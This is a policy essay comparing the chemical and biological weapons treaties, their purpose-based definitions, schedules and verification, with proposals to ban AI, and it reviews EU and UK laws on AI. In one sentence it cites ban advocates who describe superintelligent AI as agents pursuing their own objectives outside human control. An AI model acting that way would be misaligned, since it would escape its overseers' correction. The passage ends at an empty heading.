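# Chemical and biological weapons bans as models for banning AI: where the comparison fails and where it holds

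## What is being compared, and why is the comparison disputed?

Nearly every state has renounced poison gas and germ weapons by joining the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). People who want an international ban on dangerous artificial intelligence often cite these treaties as precedents because both deal with materials that factories, hospitals and laboratories handle every day. Critics answer that AI is different because it is software, is useful in nearly every trade, and is not itself a weapon. Much of the dispute concerns the object of prohibition, meaning the thing or act that a ban names. A treaty can name a substance, a device or a use, and proposals for AI also name capabilities and individual computations.

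### The two treaties

The BWC, the older of the two treaties, opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. According to the *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), a guide from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), it was the first multilateral treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. Under Article I, members agree never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The same article covers weapons and delivery equipment for such agents, and the treaty also forbids transfer. The BWC does not itself ban use but reaffirms the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which does, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*. UNODA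 counts 189 parties. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified, while Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have neither signed nor ratified.

States began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) in January 1993, and it took effect on 29 April 1997. The Arms Control Association counts 193 parties. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have neither signed nor ratified it. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and they must destroy any they hold (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). That paper, *Governing dual-use technologies*, looks for lessons for AI in case studies of earlier security agreements. Dual-use technologies have both legitimate uses and prohibited or military ones.

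The treaties differ in verification, the means by which members check that others comply. The CWC has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out routine inspections, sends fact-finding missions after alleged violations, and can mount challenge inspections. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* reports that, beyond 26 declared sites in Syria, the inspectors plan to visit more than 100 others that may have played a part in the former government's programme. Inspection does not guarantee compliance, since that government used chemical weapons while Syria was a member of the treaty.

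The BWC has nothing of the kind. According to a background paper from the United Nations (2025), members instead consult one another over problems, may ask the Security Council to investigate an alleged breach, and assist a state that a violation has put in danger. The Security Council has never carried out such an investigation, and any of its five permanent members could veto one. Russia lodged a formal complaint in October 2022 and asked for an inquiry, but the Council rejected the draft resolution on 2 November. Since 1986, members have also agreed to submit annual reports on subjects such as high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes and vaccine plants. These measures failed badly at least once, when the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme that the world learned of from defectors.

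Negotiations on a binding protocol to strengthen the BWC stopped in 2001. A working group has been trying again since the 2022 review conference, and its tenth session is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026. Yet CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a running report on those talks, argues that biological weapons did not spread in the way many commentators had feared, and that the BWC had a major part in that. Anyone who proposes "a treaty like the ones on chemical and biological weapons" therefore has to choose between rather different models.

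### How an AI model is made and run

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers start with nearly random weights and a large amount of text, images or computer code. The model predicts a piece of that data, and a computer measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. This computation is called a training run. Its size is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses, each of which is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The largest runs need so many operations that developers spread the work across thousands of specialised chips in data centres. Analysts often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

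After training, a model's weights can be stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Running the trained model to get outputs, called inference, also needs chips, but serving one user takes far fewer than training did. A company can keep the weights on its own machines and sell access, or it can release an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Once it releases the weights, it cannot practically recall the copies.

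A model's abilities can still change after its first training run. Anyone who has the weights can train them further on a small set of new examples, which is called fine-tuning. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that fine-tuning removes a model's usual safeguards easily and cheaply. Performance also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, extra training and computation that people use to bring out an ability, so a model that looks harmless in one test may prove capable in another.

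In chemistry, a precursor is an input needed to make a banned product, such as an ingredient of a nerve agent. Proposals for AI extend the term to chips, techniques and smaller models.

### The objection in print

In May 2023 a group of industry leaders and scientists ranked the danger from AI with that of nuclear war, and prominent figures called for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear facilities. Afina and Lewis (2023) replied the following month in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for Chatham House, the London policy institute. They argue that nuclear safeguards work because a bomb requires plutonium, highly enriched uranium or tritium. A state that cannot get these materials cannot build the weapon, and the materials give off measurable signatures and can be detected by inspectors in tiny traces. AI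 is "essentially software-based and general-purpose", and they think IAEA-style safeguards would not work for it because something intangible would be difficult or impossible to contain, especially as open release spreads. Afina and Lewis concede that training can take supercomputers, but they give the point little weight because the resulting applications reach every part of society. They would prefer a body like the US Food and Drug Administration for product releases, and an international scientific panel like the one for climate change.

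Two years later, Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) made the case more precisely in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025; authorship confirmed by CSET, 2025). Their argument rests on three properties. The first is generality. AI has uses in every sector, and although armed forces build it into weapons, "it is not itself a weapon". The second is excludability, the extent to which anyone can restrict access to a resource. Uranium and plutonium are excludable. In AI, chips come closest, since one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced ones and depends on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. But smugglers have moved restricted chips into China, rivals can catch up, and better algorithms reduce the need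 for hardware. The third is strategic value. Even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, whereas AI's value rises gradually with its performance. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks, might change this last point, though they regard the concept as ambiguous and unproven.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the harshest version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They accuse both Washington and Beijing of making a "category error" by treating AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and treaties can cap. In their view, AI is a general capability, and the real contest is over chips, factories, talent and energy. One model can draft a legal brief, write a phishing campaign and help to design proteins on the same day, and an inspector would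 find no change in the inventory. A note to the paper discloses that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, largely wrote the section containing these passages, with editing by the authors.

Dodge and Hochberg hold that computing time, weights, talent and electricity cannot be inspected or capped, yet they want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, cloud access, software and expertise through strict export controls. If a government can refuse a shipment of chips, then chips can evidently be controlled. The two policies differ in that a state can enforce export controls largely through its own laws and those of its allies, while inspection inside China needs Chinese consent. The need for consent is a serious difficulty, but a political one that would exist whatever category AI belonged to.

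### Arguments from the bomb, applied to gas and germs

Nearly all of these arguments are based on nuclear weapons. Dodge and Hochberg also cite German violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of later agreements, and Klyman and Piliero also start from nuclear weapons. It is unclear how much of this applies to the chemical and biological treaties.

The argument from scarce materials is much weaker when AI is compared with biological weapons. Bacteria multiply, and a laboratory can grow them without a mine or an enrichment plant. UNODA describes biological weapons as relatively easy to develop, transfer and conceal compared with other weapons of mass destruction. Biology largely lacks the excludable input that Horowitz and Kahn find lacking in AI, yet states banned biological weapons anyway. Chemistry also largely lacks the hard line between peaceful and military work that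 Klyman and Piliero find in nuclear technology but not in AI. Their example is an AI system that helps scientists make new drugs but could also help a terrorist make neurotoxins, and a well-equipped chemistry department could do both too. Nor did a few gas shells ever confer the all-or-nothing value of a nuclear bomb.

The argument about inspection carries over better, because the founders of the OPCW modelled it on the IAEA. Lena Trabucco, writing for the Hoover Institution, directly compares AI with chemical weapons. Inspectors could count chemical stockpiles and supervise their destruction, she argues, while algorithms leave few physical traces, and AI is a suite of technologies, not a single substance. Her subject is autonomous weapons, a narrower field than general-purpose AI, but the point about traces applies to both. On biological weapons, James Lewis (2026) warns in *Negotiating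 AI Limits and Biological Weapons* that dual-use applications make controls hard to design without needless restriction. He notes that earlier efforts at control even considered limits on breweries, whose equipment can also produce weapons agents.

AI's similarity to biology only partly helps advocates of an AI ban. The Biological Weapons Convention shows that states can outlaw something common, concealable and useful, but the treaty has no inspectors.

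Most of these writers criticise an "IAEA for AI", an agency that would oversee a technology states keep. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* distinguishes a non-proliferation regime from verification-backed restrictions on how anyone develops and uses AI. Under nuclear non-proliferation, five recognised powers keep their weapons and the rest are expected to forgo them. The CWC and BWC, by contrast, impose the same prohibition on every member. An argument that the nuclear bargain would not suit AI may therefore have little bearing on a ban that applies equally to all members.

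### Seven claims that usually travel together

Afina and Lewis put "software-based" and "general-purpose" in one phrase, as many critics do, but the two are independent. Chlorine is tangible and has a great many uses. The blueprint of a bomb is intangible and has one. At least seven separate claims are in circulation:

- AI is intangible. The weights are a file, which can cross a border without a truck or a ship and costs next to nothing to copy.
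- AI is general-purpose: one model serves the lawyer and the fraudster alike. The technical term at stake is distinguishability, or how easily one can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones.
- AI is central to commerce. This is a claim about money and dependence. Klyman and Piliero report that firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. Integration is the word for how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology.
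- AI is not itself a weapon. Someone has to put it to a harmful use, or build it into something that does harm.
- AI is hard to test. A laboratory can identify a nerve agent from a sample, but an examiner of a model sees only what the chosen elicitation brings out.
- AI is militarily too valuable to give up. Trabucco observes that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power.
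- AI may be dangerous through its own behaviour. Here it is mostly the advocates of a ban who insist on the difference. In Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, they describe superintelligent systems as agents that pursue their own objectives outside human control. No nerve agent does that.

These claims affect different parts of a treaty. AI's generality makes it harder to define what is banned. Copying and testing create problems for inspection, while commercial and military value affect whether governments sign. The last claim, about control, may even strengthen the case for a ban, since a weapon that nobody controls is of doubtful use to its owner.

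Defenders of the comparison reply that both treaties already ban dual-use materials according to their intended purpose, under the general-purpose criterion, so something can be banned even if it has peaceful uses. They add that AI depends on physical hardware. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) therefore starts its account of monitoring with data centres and power sources, which are visible from outside.

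### What a critic may conclude

If some of the seven claims are true, a critic might conclude that no ban is possible, that no ban can be verified, or that a ban needs to target something different. Each conclusion requires a different kind of evidence.

Dodge and Hochberg are the most pessimistic, putting the likelihood that any treaty would limit cutting-edge work in autocratic states at "essentially zero". But their main reasons, rivalry and expected cheating, would also defeat a ban on objects that could be counted perfectly. IPG-Journal's German-language essay *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle* ("No will, no control") starts from the same obstacle but is more hopeful. New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, rested on decades of negotiation and confidence-building, and its inspections covered only part of each arsenal. The willingness of both governments, rather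 than any physical form, made the weapons easy to verify. Daley similarly observes that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists.

Afina and Lewis make only the more modest claim that nobody could verify an AI ban. This does not show that a ban would be impossible or worthless, because the BWC has existed for half a century without a verification system. However, the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme in violation of the treaty, which shows the risk of a ban that nobody can verify.

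Klyman and Piliero come closest to proposing that agreements restrict something other than AI models themselves. They doubt that anyone can contain a model after its open release, but they think governments can restrict the computing power used to build one. They also think governments can agree to limit their own conduct, as the American and Chinese presidents did in 2015 when they pledged not to steal intellectual property by cyberattack. Arms control negotiators have changed what a treaty covers in response to similar difficulties before. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. The number mattered because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, though it was not the only disagreement. The treaty the two governments signed later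 that year did not cover underground tests.

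## How do the treaties ban substances that industry also needs?

Under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps it in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The Convention uses this test, called the general-purpose criterion, instead of a list to define chemical weapons. The treaty can therefore ban chlorine in a bomb while still allowing waterworks to buy it by the tonne.

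### The wording and its three tests

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention counts as toxic any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals through its action on life processes, regardless of its origin or how it is made. This definition covers chlorine, many medicines and some household chemicals. The ban also covers precursors, so a state cannot escape it by storing the ingredients of a nerve agent separately. Munitions and equipment count as chemical weapons only if they are specifically designed to release or employ such chemicals. Each element counts "together or separately", so an empty gas shell is a chemical weapon on its own.

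Article I of the BWC has much the same effect in fewer words. It bans biological agents and toxins unless their type and quantity can be justified by "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", where prophylactic means preventing disease. The BWC doesn't list the permitted purposes in more detail, and it has no exception for police work.

The CWC permits the use of toxic chemicals for four kinds of purpose: peaceful activities such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that don't depend on toxicity, as with some rocket fuels; and law enforcement, including domestic riot control. All other purposes are banned in peace as well as in war, so the ban applies to a government that poisons an exile in a foreign city.

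The tests of type and quantity limit what a stated purpose can excuse. A defence laboratory can justify keeping a little sarin, a nerve agent, to test its gas masks, but a fertiliser company cannot, because no step in making fertiliser requires it. Even the laboratory could not justify fifty tonnes, because testing masks takes very little. A holder has to pass all three tests, and the order of the wording matters because it makes the ban the starting point and the permitted purpose the exception.

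### Why negotiators gave up on lists

Diplomats came to this rule after simpler ones had failed. In July 1920 Britain asked a commission of military officers at the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, about poison gas as a weapon. According to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025), the officers saw no use in limiting peacetime production, since this would not restrict use in war, and thought a ban on laboratory research out of the question. The French delegate René Viviani argued that nobody could stop the use of gas without stopping its manufacture, and that this would be even harder than stopping the manufacture of guns and ammunition.

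The Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 fared no better when it looked at the gases themselves. *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a history on Zanders's research site The Trench, quotes the conference's chemical subcommittee, which concluded that restricting the manufacture of any particular gas was impossible because several war gases had large and growing peacetime uses. The subcommittee also rejected limits based on the kind of gas or its effects on people, and proposed to forbid only gas attacks on cities and other large groups of non-combatants. Elihu Root, an American delegate, countered with a resolution against any use of gas in war. The conference adopted it, but the treaty containing it never took effect because France objected to the clauses on submarines. Zanders argues that the delegates had no way to choose between definitions because they had not decided whether to control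 battlefield use, stockpiles or production capacity.

In May 1925, at a League conference on the arms trade, US Senator Theodore Burton proposed a ban on exporting gases "intended or designed for use in connection with operations of war". His wording already defined the banned gases by their purpose, but officials would have had to apply it to ordinary cargo. According to Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015), the conference's technical committee consulted scientists, including Professor Mayer of the Collège de France, who said that most of the substances were common materials and that making them differed very little from making pharmaceuticals. Professor Zanetti of Columbia University warned that chemical factories could switch to war production almost overnight. States without a chemical industry also objected that an export ban would leave them without gas while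 their industrial neighbours made their own.

The delegates settled on a ban on use, the Geneva Protocol, signed on 17 June 1925. It prohibits poisonous gases in war and, following a Polish proposal, bacteriological methods. A ban on use avoids the industrial problem, since releasing gas at an enemy has no commercial purpose, but it does not restrict factories or stockpiles. Zanders points out that the parties bound themselves only towards one another, so a state could answer gas with gas, and several governments added reservations saying so explicitly. The CWC and BWC later removed this exception for retaliation by binding each member regardless of what other states do.

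To prevent chemical war, governments would have to forbid preparations in peacetime, which again raised the question of chemical factories. In 1932 the Disarmament Conference in Geneva appointed a special committee with members from fourteen states. Its first findings, published in the League of Nations' *Report to the General Commission* (1932), based the definition on harmful effects on living creatures rather than a list of poisons, so that it would also cover substances not yet discovered. The committee added that chemicals are weapons "only in virtue of the use that is made of them". The Trench (2015) traces the foundations of the general-purpose criterion to this document.

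The committee's second set of findings, in December, was more pessimistic. The conference had asked whether states could ban substances that had no use except in war. In the League of Nations' *Reply to the Questionnaire Submitted by the Bureau to the Special Committee* (1932), the experts answered that a few such substances existed, including mustard gas. But any list would soon need amending, as ordinary research turned up new poisons or someone found a peaceful use for an old one. Manufacturers could also make mustard gas quickly from thiodiglycol, sulphur chloride and ethylene, all easy to buy. The experts feared that banning such ingredients too would place "insuperable obstacles" in the way of the chemical industry.

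Another possibility in the questionnaire was to leave manufacture and trade free and outlaw only the intention to wage chemical war. The experts doubted that anyone could prove this intention. A government might support its chemical industry because its farmers needed fertiliser, and a firm might hold large stocks in case fashions in dye changed or a plague of insects increased demand for insecticide. Abnormal stocks could be one indication among several, but not proof. The experts thought that others could fairly demand a justification from a government only if it was having substances made for itself that had no use except in war.

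Negotiators nonetheless wrote intent into a draft treaty. SIPRI's *CB Disarmament Negotiations, 1920-1970* (1971) lists separate sections on use, preparation and supervision in the British draft disarmament convention. Draft articles from the conference would have banned substances suited only to chemical war, except in quantities needed for protective experiments, medical research and laboratory work. They would have banned dual-use substances only if the holder intended to use them in breach of the treaty. According to The Trench, the conference's draft treaty was the first full statement of this intent criterion. The conference ended in November 1934 without an agreement, and no treaty in force included the criterion until the BWC.

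### What the schedules do

The CWC brought back lists, but uses them to determine what members must declare to the OPCW and which sites its inspectors routinely visit. Three schedules in an annex name chemicals and families of chemicals, and the annex states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The schedules apply mostly under Article VI, which covers lawful industry and is titled "Activities Not Prohibited under this Convention" in OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the organisation's outline of the treaty.

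The drafters sorted chemicals by the danger they pose and by how much civilian industry needs them.

| Group | Examples | Civilian use | When a site must declare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | Little or none | Almost always, under the special limits below |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol; BZ, an incapacitating drug | Some, but not in large commercial quantities | Above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical |
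| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide, the sulphur chlorides | Often large-scale | Above 30 tonnes of production a year |
| On no schedule | Chlorine, ethylene | Very large-scale | No threshold for chlorine; separate rules cover many organic chemicals |

The three ingredients of mustard gas that worried the League's experts now fall into three different rows. Thiodiglycol, which has modest uses in inks and dyes, gets closer attention than the sulphur chlorides, and ethylene, which plastics makers use in enormous volumes, is on no schedule at all. All three are still precursors under Article II, so a state that bought any of them, including ethylene, to make mustard gas would break the treaty.

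Besides requiring declarations, the treaty lets members hold Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, which rules out general industrial and agricultural use. A state may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total at any time, and may acquire no more than one tonne in a calendar year. Most production must take place in a single small-scale facility, whose reaction vessels may hold no more than 100 litres each and, leaving aside the smallest, 500 litres in total. One further facility may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes. Other facilities may each make up to 10 kilograms a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals, and a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for those purposes need not declare it.

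These figures are only ceilings, and the general criterion still applies below them. A tonne of nerve agent could kill a great many people, and a state that held 900 kilograms would still have to show that its research or protective work needed that much.

### Chlorine, sarin and botulinum toxin

Chlorine was used in the first large gas attack of the First World War, in April 1915, but it is on none of the schedules. Suppose a waterworks treats 100 million litres a day and adds two milligrams of chlorine to each litre. It uses 200 kilograms a day and needs six tonnes for a month's reserve. The works passes all three tests because its purpose is peaceful, chlorine is a standard disinfectant, and the amount it stores matches the amount of water it treats.

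A factory that makes PVC, a common plastic, can use hundreds of tonnes of chlorine in a day. Six tonnes would be a small reserve there, while 600 tonnes at the waterworks would need an explanation. The right amount depends on what the holder does with the chlorine, so the treaty requires the quantity to suit the purpose and does not set a general cap.

The same chlorine fails the test of purpose when it is put in a bomb, whatever the amount. In January 2023, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped two chlorine cylinders on apartment buildings in Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people. The cylinders were of a kind that industry uses, and the gas was chemically the same as the chlorine in a waterworks. The breach began before the attack, because the chlorine became a chemical weapon under Article II once officials set it aside for that use,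 even if it was still in a warehouse next to cylinders for the water supply.

Sarin is at the other extreme. It has almost no civilian use, so holding any calls for an explanation, which is almost certainly research or protection. Whether the purpose is permitted therefore depends mostly on the type of chemical rather than the quantity. Even so, the League's experts were right that a poison may acquire a peaceful use. Doctors have treated cancers with a nitrogen mustard, a Schedule 1 chemical related to mustard gas. An absolute ban would have taken away this medicine, but the CWC's exception for medical purposes permits it.

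Both treaties cover botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, although it appears on none of the CWC's schedules. Doctors inject it to relieve muscle spasms and migraine, and to smooth wrinkles. A typical vial holds roughly a billionth of a gram of the active toxin. Iraq told United Nations inspectors that before the 1991 Gulf War it had produced about 19,000 litres of concentrated toxin, more than any clinic or vaccine programme could need. For amounts in between, which a pharmaceutical company might justify and a government might misuse, judging the purpose depends on records, customers and equipment.

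### Disputed edges

Tear gas has been difficult to regulate since the time of the League of Nations. In May 1932 one delegation argued that police should be free to use it because the alternative was often bloodshed. The committee agreed, but it would not exempt tear gas in war, since observers would struggle to tell gases apart and might make false accusations in good faith. By December the League's experts had proposed a way to separate police use from military use. States would report what tear gas their police held, and in what kind and number of devices, and a commission would check whether the stock was out of proportion to police needs. The CWC's test of quantity is similar.

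The CWC treats tear gas in much the same way. Police may use riot-control agents, which briefly irritate or disable people, and member states must declare which ones they hold. But armies may not use them as a method of warfare. This rule was already in a working draft of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty. The treaty defines neither "law enforcement" nor "method of warfare", and states have interpreted the terms differently. A 1975 US order still allows some defensive military uses, such as rescuing aircrew or controlling rioting prisoners of war. In November 2024 the OPCW reported that a grenade and soil from a Ukrainian trench contained the tear gas CS, though it did not say who had used it.

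Drugs that act on the central nervous system caused a more serious dispute. In October 2002 Russian forces ended a hostage-taking in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an aerosol of fentanyl-type drugs. Some 130 hostages died, most from the drugs. The treaty permits law enforcement "including" riot control, which suggests that police may use some toxic chemicals other than tear gas. The exception is also usually taken to cover executions by lethal injection. Critics argued that an aerosol can never fit the purpose of a rescue. A dose that subdues a gunman may kill a child, and people in a crowded hall breathe in very different amounts, whereas an anaesthetist adjusts the dose for each patient.

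In December 2021 the members of the CWC voted 85 to 10, with Russia among those opposed, to adopt an understanding that aerosolised use of such drugs is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. The decision covers only aerosols. It also shows a drawback of basing a ban on purposes, because two governments can agree about the chemical, the amount and what happened, and still disagree about whether the purpose is lawful. A list of substances leaves less room for such disputes.

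Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents in secret, and no schedule named them until 2020. Yet the one that attackers used against Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Salisbury, England, in March 2018 was already a chemical weapon in law, because it was toxic and the attackers had no permitted purpose. The criterion covered poisons unknown to the people who wrote it, as the committee of May 1932 had hoped. Supervision lagged behind the ban. Any state that held Novichoks as weapons had to declare and destroy them, but until 2020 the one-tonne ceiling and the routine declarations for Schedule 1 did not apply to laboratories that kept them for research.

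Members closed that gap in November 2019, when they adopted two proposals to enlarge Schedule 1, one from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and the other from Russia. The additions took effect in June 2020 and were the first changes to the schedules since the treaty began. They name whole families of related molecules, so a chemist cannot evade them by changing a single atom. They came two years after Salisbury and decades after the agents were invented. That delay would have mattered far more if the ban itself had depended on the list.

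### What the criterion needs in order to work

Banning a substance by purpose requires knowing who holds it and why. The waterworks, the plastics factory and the air force are identifiable, and each can explain why it has chlorine. The League's experts worried that private firms might prepare for chemical war while their government disclaimed responsibility, so they suggested requiring a government licence to make poisons useful only in war. Some even proposed a compulsory society of chemists that would expel members who worked on chemical weapons. The CWC more conventionally requires every member state to forbid its own people and companies to do what the treaty forbids states to do.

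Inspectors also need evidence to check the holder's account against. Because they cannot observe intent, they examine tonnage, reaction vessels, storage tanks, sales records and munitions, and take samples. In 1932 the experts thought such signs too weak to be of much practical use and advised against sending foreign inspectors into every factory. They were considering each sign largely by itself, without decades of declarations for comparison. Under the CWC, an inspector can ask why a site's output does not match last year's figures, or why a supposed pesticide plant has equipment that no pesticide requires. One objection from 1932 still stands, however. A country with a strong chemical industry can convert its factories quickly once a war begins, even if it uses them for honest purposes today.

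These signs of purpose are much weaker in biology. The experts of 1932 concluded that nobody could prevent preparations for bacteriological war, because hospitals and laboratories everywhere kept virulent cultures for good medical reasons. Inspectors of chemicals rely heavily on quantity, but quantity reveals less about purpose when the material can reproduce. One vial of anthrax bacteria in a freezer is consistent with vaccine research, yet it can seed a large fermenter within days. The BWC has no inspectors, so its members have to judge one another's purposes from signs like these, largely from the outside.

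## Can AI be banned by purpose in the same way?

The CWC's treatment of chlorine is a good reply to critics who say only that AI is too useful to ban. But it is not obvious what the treaty's tests of purpose, type and quantity would mean for software.

Treaty drafters have relied on purpose for other technologies too. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, compare AI to electricity and think banning all of it would be like nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization". Those states did restrict particular products of industry, such as poison gas and exploding bullets, but rules that named a technical detail were easy to evade. The pre-war ban on gas covered only gas released from projectiles, so Germany could release chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915 without technically breaking it. The later protocol on blinding lasers bans the use of laser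 weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and sets no limit on a laser's power. Lamberth and Scharre count it as a success so far.

However, a laser weapon is a narrow device, and an engineer can get some idea of its intended purpose from its design. Many AI systems are much less specialized.

### Writing the rule

A direct adaptation of the CWC might ban developing, holding, supplying or using AI systems unless they are for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities fit that purpose.

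The first problem is scope. The CWC applies its purpose test only to toxic chemicals and their precursors. AI has no single property that corresponds to toxicity, so the rule would cover even spelling checkers. Such a broad rule could still be workable, since household bleach is in a similar legal position and nobody has to justify having it. Listing the permitted purposes would be harder. The CWC can name four kinds because people use poisons for only a limited number of things, whereas a list for AI would have to include most human activity. Drafters would probably list the forbidden purposes instead, such as making weapons of mass destruction or attacking power grids. They would then lose much of the CWC's advantage, because an unforeseen harmful purpose would stay legal until someone added it to the list.

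It is also unclear whose purpose should count. A cylinder of chlorine has one holder at a time, and usually one use. A company that sells access to an AI model may have millions of customers, who use the same weights for tasks such as homework and tax returns, and occasionally for fraud. A rule based on the customer's purpose would be a ban on use, and much of it would duplicate ordinary criminal law. A rule based on the developer's purpose would allow almost every general model, since the developer wants to sell a useful assistant. Lawmakers could hold developers responsible for misuse that they ought to foresee. That may be sensible, but it would be a duty of care rather than a ban by purpose, because a developer could breach it through carelessness alone.

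"Type" is more promising, because a bank cannot easily explain why its customer-service software needs to give expert advice on growing pathogens, just as a fertiliser company cannot easily explain a stock of sarin. The rule could require the bank to use a narrower model or block that ability. But a general model acquires many abilities together from broad training, and its developer can claim that all of them suit the purpose of general assistance. A treaty could rule out such a vague purpose and require a separate justification for each dangerous ability. Negotiators would then have to name those abilities, which would partly turn the rule into a ban on capabilities.

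"Quantity" is the term that fits AI worst. It could refer to the number of copies, the size of the training run, the computation spent on running the model, or the number of outputs. One copy can serve many people, and the size of a training run helps predict a model's likely strength but reveals little about its intended use. Computation spent on running the model is more informative when the task is narrow. A hospital that reads 500 scans a day needs a roughly predictable amount, much as a waterworks needs a predictable amount of chlorine. If the hospital's machines did a hundred times that much work, an inspector could reasonably ask why. The surplus would show that the hospital was doing something else, but the inspector would need other evidence to find out what it was.

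### Laws already in force or on the way

Legislators have nevertheless banned some AI systems by purpose or use. These laws apply at different stages, as arms-control agreements do. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of agreement: those that block access to a technology, those that forbid making or storing a weapon, and those that restrict only its use in war.

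Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It originally listed eight prohibited practices, including manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm, scoring citizens on their social behaviour so as to treat them unfairly, and building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. Most of the bans cover placing a system on the market, putting it into service (supplying it for first use or starting to use one's own) and using it. Several clauses ban putting a system into service only "for this specific purpose". The ban on live biometric identification by police in public places covers only use and has exceptions, such as searching for a kidnapping victim.

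The clause on emotions in Article 5 of the EU AI Act comes closest to the chemical rule. It bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, a call centre may not use voice analysis to track its employees' anger, but Article 5 does not stop it from tracking its customers' anger. The software could be the same in both cases, so whether a use is unlawful depends on whom the company analyses and why. An authority can check this because a workplace has managers, contracts and staff who can complain.

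From 2 December 2026, an amendment adds bans on AI systems for making non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. These bans belong to the same market law, so they cover supply and use but not possession of the software. During the negotiations, the European Parliament proposed exempting systems with effective safety measures against such images. Under that approach, a regulator would check whether the maker of a general image generator had taken adequate steps to prevent it from undressing people, and would not have to prove that the maker intended that use.

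The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A firm could therefore build a prohibited system in its laboratory without breaching Article 5.

The United Kingdom's Crime and Policing Act 2026 applies earlier. It criminalises making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply an image generator for child sexual abuse material, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The definition covers anything, including a program or electronic information, "made or adapted" for creating such images or helping to create them. Many of the Act's provisions take effect only when ministers make regulations. Ministers also sought a power to authorise developers and child-protection bodies to test whether models can produce this material, which resembles the CWC's allowance for laboratories to keep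 small amounts of nerve agent for testing gas masks.

The UK offence covers only models "made or adapted" to produce abuse material. Someone who fine-tunes an ordinary image model on such material has adapted it, and the resulting file is illegal to possess even if it has never produced a picture. The unmodified model is not illegal to possess, although a determined user might get an illegal picture out of it. That user would commit the older offence of making an indecent image of a child.

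| Rule | Making the system | Possessing it | Supplying it | Using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 5, most clauses | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU Article 5, live biometric identification by police | No | No | No | Yes, with exceptions |
| EU bans on intimate and child-abuse imagery | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| UK image-generator offence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Through older offences on the images |

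These laws show that a legislature can ban AI by purpose and make possessing such AI a crime. They work best against a product whose purpose is clear from its training, its menus or its advertising. They also apply to companies and individuals that a state can fine or prosecute, whereas an arms treaty has to bind the state itself.

### Autonomous weapons

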